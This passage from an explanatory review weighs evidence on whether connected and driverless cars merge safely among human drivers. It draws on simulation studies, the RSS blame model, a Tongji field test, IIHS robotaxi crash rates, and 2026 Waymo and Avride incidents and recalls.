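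The clearest benefit of assigning responsibility was that it kept traffic moving. When the system assigned it equally to all CAVs, the average speed fell from 22.0 to 13.9 m/s and the success rate from 31% to 13%. Traffic slowed because every CAV became more cautious, instead of the system correcting mainly the ones that caused the danger. The crash rate rose from 4.7% to 6.7%, a difference of six crashes in 300 runs, which could be chance. With neither responsibility assignment nor the safety check on policy updates, 14.3% of runs had a crash.

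Incorrect links can place responsibility on the wrong vehicle. In a separate test, three simulated vehicles partly copied one another and partly followed a hidden shared preference. When copying was fairly common, the system found both real links and almost no false ones. When copying was rare, it still found the real links more than 90% of the time, but it also reported one false link in 68% of cases and a different one in 57%.

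*CARGO* includes a mathematical result on safety costs that holds only if the estimated costs are not too low. According to the paper, its safety margins "do not establish unconditional safety".

### Three meanings of "no collisions"

A paper's claim of no collisions may mean one of three things, each of which needs different evidence: that none happened in its tests, that none can happen under its stated assumptions, or that the CAV won't be to blame for any that happen.

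| Claim | Evidence | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| No collisions in tests | A count of runs | Collisions too rare for the count, or with other kinds of driver |
| No collisions under stated assumptions | A proof | Collisions when a driver or sensor breaks an assumption |
| No collisions for which the CAV is to blame | A proof and a rule for assigning blame | Collisions that other drivers cause |

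A system's test results may not carry over even to a similar simulator. Chen and colleagues' system had no collisions in about 90 dense runs in their own study, but crashed in 10.7% of dense runs in the *CARGO* study. If its true collision rate in the first study had been 10.7%, the chance of 90 clean runs would have been about one in 25,000. The collision rate of *MAPPO-PIS* rose from 4% in its own densest test to 41.7% in the *CARGO* study. The *CARGO* tests used a wider range of starting speeds, which may explain some of these increases. Researchers may also tune other people's methods less carefully than their own.

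Testing alone can't realistically show that fatal crashes are extremely rare. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours of driving and want self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer. Showing this would take at least a billion hours of testing, or about 30 billion miles, and a change to the planning software would mean repeating the tests. They don't think simulation avoids the problem, because a simulator that is accurate for one driving policy may be wrong for another. If a new policy makes an odd move that confuses real drivers, the simulated drivers may not react.

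A safety proof avoids the need for billions of hours of testing, but it covers only drivers who stay within its assumed limits. For Kamran and colleagues' car, the worst-case checks support this kind of conditional claim, while the collision-free tests support a claim about how often collisions occur. Some simulated drivers exceeded the limits the planner assumes, so neither result confirms the other.

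RSS is meant to support the third claim. Its proof that nobody crashes requires everyone to follow the rules, so with human drivers on the road, RSS guarantees only that the CAV won't cause a crash. Suppose CAV 1 merges 80 m ahead of Driver B, slightly more than the required 78 m, and later brakes at 8 m/s² because of debris on the road. Driver B is looking at a phone, reacts after 3 s instead of 1 s, brakes at 4 m/s², and hits CAV 1 at 16.5 m/s (59 km/h). Driver B broke one of the proof's assumptions, so the proof is still valid and CAV 1 is not to blame under RSS, even though its passengers have been in a serious crash.

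RSS does require a car to avoid such a crash if it can do so without causing another, for example by changing lanes. But it works out the escape by assuming that the other car will keep its current acceleration, a prediction that can be wrong. A court might also assign blame differently. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call RSS an interpretation of the duty of care and acknowledge that what counts as careful driving depends on social norms, which change over time and which courts gradually clarify after accidents.

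## Evidence from real roads

On 14 February 2016, a test car from Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, hit a bus in Mountain View, California, after its software predicted that the bus would let it in. The car was about to turn right when sandbags near a storm drain blocked its path, so it stopped at the right-hand edge of a lane wide enough for two lines of traffic. After other vehicles had passed, it moved back towards the centre at about 2 mph (0.9 m/s) while the bus approached at 15 mph (6.7 m/s). According to Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016), the car had detected the bus but predicted that it would yield because the car was ahead. The German broadcaster DW reported that the car's left front fender hit the side of the bus.

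The test driver had been watching the bus in the mirror and also expected it to slow down or stop, so an experienced person's judgement was no better than the software's in this case.

The wrong prediction was probably only part of the problem. Assuming a half-second response and braking at 4 m/s², the car could have stopped within about 0.6 m, so it could have kept checking whether the bus was slowing until just before they touched. With the limits used earlier for Driver B, the RSS distance rules would have required about 17 m of clear road between the car and the bus behind it, without relying on a prediction. The bus would have needed more room if its driver avoided hard braking because of standing passengers.

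Google's engineers simulated thousands of variations of the incident, then changed the software so that it rated buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield. In effect, the car's initial estimate of whether a driver would yield now depended on the type of vehicle. Chen and colleagues' policy couldn't make this distinction, because its inputs are the same for a bus and a small car at the same position and speed. The collision illustrates the problem but doesn't show how Waymo's cars merge today, because the software has changed a great deal since 2016.

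### A field test with one human driver

*Scenes from the streets* describes a car that did not correct its prediction in time. A system from Tongji University, which its developers have tried with real cars, keeps correcting its predictions during the encounter. In *Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed Traffic* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the CAVs plan for every vehicle near an intersection, including the human-driven ones, and revise the plan when a driver doesn't follow it.

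The planning method is a potential game, in which one score for the whole group also reflects what each vehicle wants. For a single moment, and leaving out some weights, vehicle $i$'s own score is

$$u_i = r_i(a_i) + \sum_{j\neq i} r_{ij}(a_i,a_j),$$

where $r_i$ covers its own progress and comfort. The term $r_{ij}$ is the difference between the times at which vehicles $i$ and $j$ would reach the point where their paths cross, so a higher value is safer. The group's score includes every vehicle's own part but counts each pair only once:

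$$S = \sum_i r_i(a_i) + \sum_{i<j} r_{ij}(a_i,a_j).$$

When one vehicle changes its action, its own score and the group's score change by the same amount. Suppose slowing down lowers CAV 1's score by one point but also adds 1.5 s to the difference between its arrival time and Driver B's, which is worth 1.5 points. Both scores rise by 0.5. When the group's score is as high as possible, no vehicle can improve its own score by changing only its own action, so the vehicles are in a Nash equilibrium.

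The full method adds two kinds of weight. The first is the Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much each member contributes to a group's result. It gives a vehicle in the middle of the intersection more influence on the plan than one that is leaving. The second describes how much each human driver cares about making progress and about keeping clear of others. The system adjusts this second kind by comparing each driver's predicted and actual behavior. If a driver keeps accelerating when the plan has them slowing down, the system gives more weight to that driver's progress and the CAVs make room.

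These extra weights undermine the equilibrium argument because the best plan for the group may no longer be best for each vehicle in it. A vehicle's own score uses its own weight for keeping clear of others, but the group's score uses the average of the two vehicles' weights. If CAV 1's weight is 1 and Driver B's is 0.2, the average is 0.6. Slowing down then changes the group's score by 0.6 × 1.5 − 1 = −0.1, but changes CAV 1's own score by 1 × 1.5 − 1 = 0.5.

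Fang and colleagues first simulated an intersection without traffic lights, using human drivers modelled on recordings from Shanghai. They ran 100 trials for each share of CAVs. One trial in 100 had a collision when CAVs made up 37.5% of the traffic, and one in 100 did at 50%. There were no collisions at higher shares, although by the rule of three the true rate at each higher share could still be 3%. Correcting the human drivers' weights halved the number of trials that ended in a crash or took longer than 40 s, from 42 to 21 of the 500 trials with human drivers. A difference that large would occur by chance only about one time in 100.

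With the more realistic drivers, five of the six comparison methods that Fang and colleagues tested succeeded less often as the share of CAVs rose, which contradicts much earlier research. They explain that the earlier studies mostly modeled human drivers with the IDM, which in effect made them take turns in order of arrival. If they are right, some of the benefits attributed to CAVs in other simulations may come from modeling human drivers as unusually orderly.

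The field tests at the Tongji Small Town test site covered intersections and roundabouts but not motorway merges. Each test involved five to twelve vehicles, of which two or three were real CAVs and most of the others existed only in a simulation linked to the real cars. Safety drivers sat in the CAVs. The paper describes two intersection runs in detail.

| | Comparison run | Run with the potential game |
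|---|---|---|
| What controlled the two CAVs | A self-driving startup's software | Fang and colleagues' method |
| Real human-driven car | One, with an experienced driver | One, whose driver received suggested actions |
| Virtual human-driven vehicles | None | Three |
| Result | Deadlock after about 10 s, and both safety drivers had to take over | All vehicles got through |

In the comparison run, all three cars accelerated for eight seconds, braked hard when they came close together, and stopped. The human driver left first. The CAVs remained stopped until their safety drivers took over at about 24 s and 35 s, a real-world example of the freezing robot problem.

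In the other run, one virtual driver ignored the plan and kept accelerating. The system reclassified this driver as aggressive and slowed a CAV to let the driver through. The real driver, who was free to ignore the suggested speeds, considered speeding up two seconds into the run. A second later, the real driver noticed several fast vehicles approaching and followed the suggested speed.

The difference between the runs can't be credited to the potential game, because the human driver also had information in the second run that they lacked in the first. A driver who knows the CAVs' goals is much easier to cooperate with than Driver B. Each system was also run only once. If both systems deadlocked half the time, a pair of runs would produce this result one time in four. The study's success and collision rates all come from simulation, so the field test shows that the method can run on real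 cars but doesn't measure how much it helps.

The system also had information that a CAV on an open road would lack. Fang and colleagues assume that every vehicle within 80 m sends its exact position and speed, and that nobody suddenly changes destination.

Wang and colleagues' track test involved a merge between real cars, but the car on the main road followed a script. Fang and colleagues' driver made real decisions, but at an intersection. A convincing test would combine a real merge with real decisions, using many drivers who receive no suggestions and don't know whether the car beside them will try to merge.

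### What robotaxi crash rates measure

Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, share the road every day with human drivers whose intentions they cannot observe. The largest independent comparison with human drivers comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars were in 1.28 crashes per million miles from 2021 to 2024, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's rate is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles (80 million km).

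The study contains no motorway driving, because Waymo's driverless cars did not use motorways in those years and Teoh and colleagues excluded motorway driving from the human figures to match. It also has no category for merging. The nearest category is sideswipes, in which the sides of two vehicles touch, which often happens when one car moves into another's lane.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo's rate as a share of the human rate (95% interval) |
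|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 32% (25–40%) |
| Sideswipe | 9 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 23% (12–45%) |
| From the side or at an angle | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 39% (26–59%) |
| Hit the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 9% (2–37%) |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 60% (35–103%) |

The last two rows cover crashes between two vehicles, one in front and one behind, so the human rates in them are equal. Waymo's cars were in front in 13 of 15, as one would expect from a car that keeps its distance but can't control the driver behind it. Being hit from behind is a serious risk for CAV 1 because a merging car depends on Driver B to react.

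Three of the nine sideswipes involved vehicles travelling in opposite directions, so only six could have come from a lane change or merge, though some of the angled crashes may have too. Waymo's low sideswipe rate is therefore encouraging, but it is weak evidence about merging in particular, especially at 25 m/s (56 mph). Only one of Waymo's 64 crashes happened when its car had been travelling at 45 mph or more.

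Robotaxi companies had to report even light contact to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, whereas people often don't report minor crashes to anyone. To compare robotaxis with human drivers, Teoh and colleagues read the companies' descriptions and counted crashes that they judged a reasonable person would have called the police about. They also counted doubtful cases.

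The overall result doesn't depend on judging every crash correctly. The researchers excluded 308 of the 372 reported crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars as too minor, and nearly half of those 308 would have to count before Waymo's crash rate matched the human one. Excluding minor crashes had a stronger effect on the kind of crash most relevant to merging. Across all robotaxi companies, only 15 of 134 sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction counted. The comparison would usually omit a light scrape during a failed merge, even though it would show that a car had misjudged another driver.

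The mix of cities makes little difference to the comparison. If human drivers had covered Waymo's miles in each city at their usual crash rates, they would have had about 192 crashes, three times as many as Waymo had. The mix of roads within those cities could matter more. Almost half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Teoh and colleagues couldn't adjust for this because they had no mileage data by road type.

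Converting a rate per mile into a rate per merge also requires knowing how often cars merge. If people changed lanes only once every ten miles, for example, their sideswipe rate would be one for every 130,000 lane changes, and a CAV would need about 390,000 merges without a crash to show that it was at least as safe. A few hundred simulated runs, such as the 300 in *CARGO*'s densest test, are therefore far too few to show whether a system merges as safely as people do.

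The result applies only to Waymo, because other companies don't publish their driverless mileage. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the current data collection system is too weak to continuously monitor a large expansion.

### Off the motorway again

Waymo has since carried passengers on motorways, but it has had to stop twice in 2026. Holt's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports that Waymo paused the service in May, after several cars drove into sections closed for construction, and began to restore it in July. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed that month, gives two possible causes. The software could fail to recognise a construction zone or give too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

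On 5 November, three driverless Waymos entered another construction zone. The next day, one tried to get past police vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's motorways on 11 November, and Waymo suspended motorway rides everywhere (ABC News, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). These rides had been available in five of Waymo's 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). Waymo gave no date for resuming them but continued testing on motorways with specialists behind the wheel. California will lift its restrictions once the company shows that it has corrected the problems.

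Both kinds of incident involve situations that a merging CAV has to handle, although neither was a failed merge and Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in the November construction-zone incidents. A closed lane forces every driver in it to merge, often with little warning. In the other case, the police were conducting a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow or stop all the traffic behind them. Choi and colleagues' coordinator does something similar with a single CAV, but their simulated drivers could not overtake. In the real traffic break, a Waymo vehicle tried to get around the vehicles holding it back, even though they were police cars.

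### A recall over merging

A recall by Avride, a robotaxi startup, concerns merging. The company has operated in Dallas since December 2025, with some of its cars available through Uber. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into crashes in Dallas and Austin that involved changing lanes, responding to vehicles in or entering the lane ahead, and responding to objects that partly blocked the lane. Carrier Management (2026) reported that NHTSA was concerned about 16 crashes, one of which caused a minor injury, and suspected that the cars were too assertive and not capable enough.

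Avride recalled its software in August. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* covers 223 vehicles that could merge without yielding or without keeping a safe margin. According to the report, the investigation was based on 21 incidents, all reported between December 2025 and April 2026. Without Avride's mileage, these counts can't be used to compare its crash rate with Waymo's or human drivers'.

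The failure behind Avride's recall was the opposite of the deadlock in Fang and colleagues' comparison run. A designer can reduce deadlocks by letting a car accept smaller gaps or assume other drivers will brake, but drivers on public roads have not agreed to make room. A policy developed among IDM drivers could seem safe while depending on braking that real drivers don't always provide. It is unknown whether the fault in Avride's software arose this way.

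Crash reports that Avride filed with NHTSA also describe drivers whose intentions its cars could not observe. In a report from April, copied in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), an Avride car moved from the left lane to the middle lane to pass a parked truck. A pickup in the right lane then started moving into the middle lane too, and the two vehicles touched. In the May report, also in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), an Avride car was merging into the middle lane from the right while a driver on the left entered it without signalling. The Avride car stopped to avoid that driver, and the report gives its speed in the resulting collision as 0 mph.

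Both narratives come from Avride, which has an interest in how they read. They still point to a conflict that many simulations leave out, in which two drivers two lanes apart decide to move into the same gap in the lane between them. The gap was open when each driver made that decision. This conflict can't happen in simulations with a single main lane, such as those by Choi and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues.

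### Merging without messages

The robotaxi record is only indirect evidence about cooperative merging. Robotaxis don't negotiate merges by radio with other makers' vehicles, so even two self-driving cars from different companies have to predict each other's movements. Waymo's crash rate may indicate how well a car can drive among people without cooperation, but not how much it would help if another connected vehicle announced that it would open a gap.

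Such messages might have prevented some crashes. Teoh and colleagues mention two minor sideswipes in 2023, each between two cars belonging to Cruise, another robotaxi company. They don't describe the causes, and a message wouldn't have helped if, for example, one car had misjudged its own position. But if each car failed to predict the other's next move, intent sharing might have helped, because neither car had to guess what a human driver was thinking.

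Cars from different makers need to use the same kind of message to coordinate. SAE has a standard for sharing and coordinating manoeuvres, J3186, in addition to the J3216 classes of cooperation described earlier. A standard helps CAV 1 only if the cars around its gap also follow it. If 10% of vehicles did, spread at random through the traffic, the car behind a given gap could answer one time in ten, and the cars at both ends could answer one time in a hundred. At 70%, both could answer about half the time.

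Several of the simulated gains described earlier, including those reported by Choi and colleagues, also depended on CAVs making up a large share of traffic. A carmaker that equips its cars early would therefore get little benefit until others do the same.

Fang and colleagues had to add a communication unit to the human-driven car in their test so that it could receive suggestions. They name data privacy, cybersecurity and legal requirements as obstacles to using their system on open roads. They also note that China's national innovation centre for connected vehicles has made cooperative driving a priority for the next stage of development. An operator with a large fleet could start sooner by having its own cars share their plans, since it wouldn't need to agree on a standard with anyone else. It could then compare merges between two of its cars with and without the messages, on the same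 roads and among the same human drivers.
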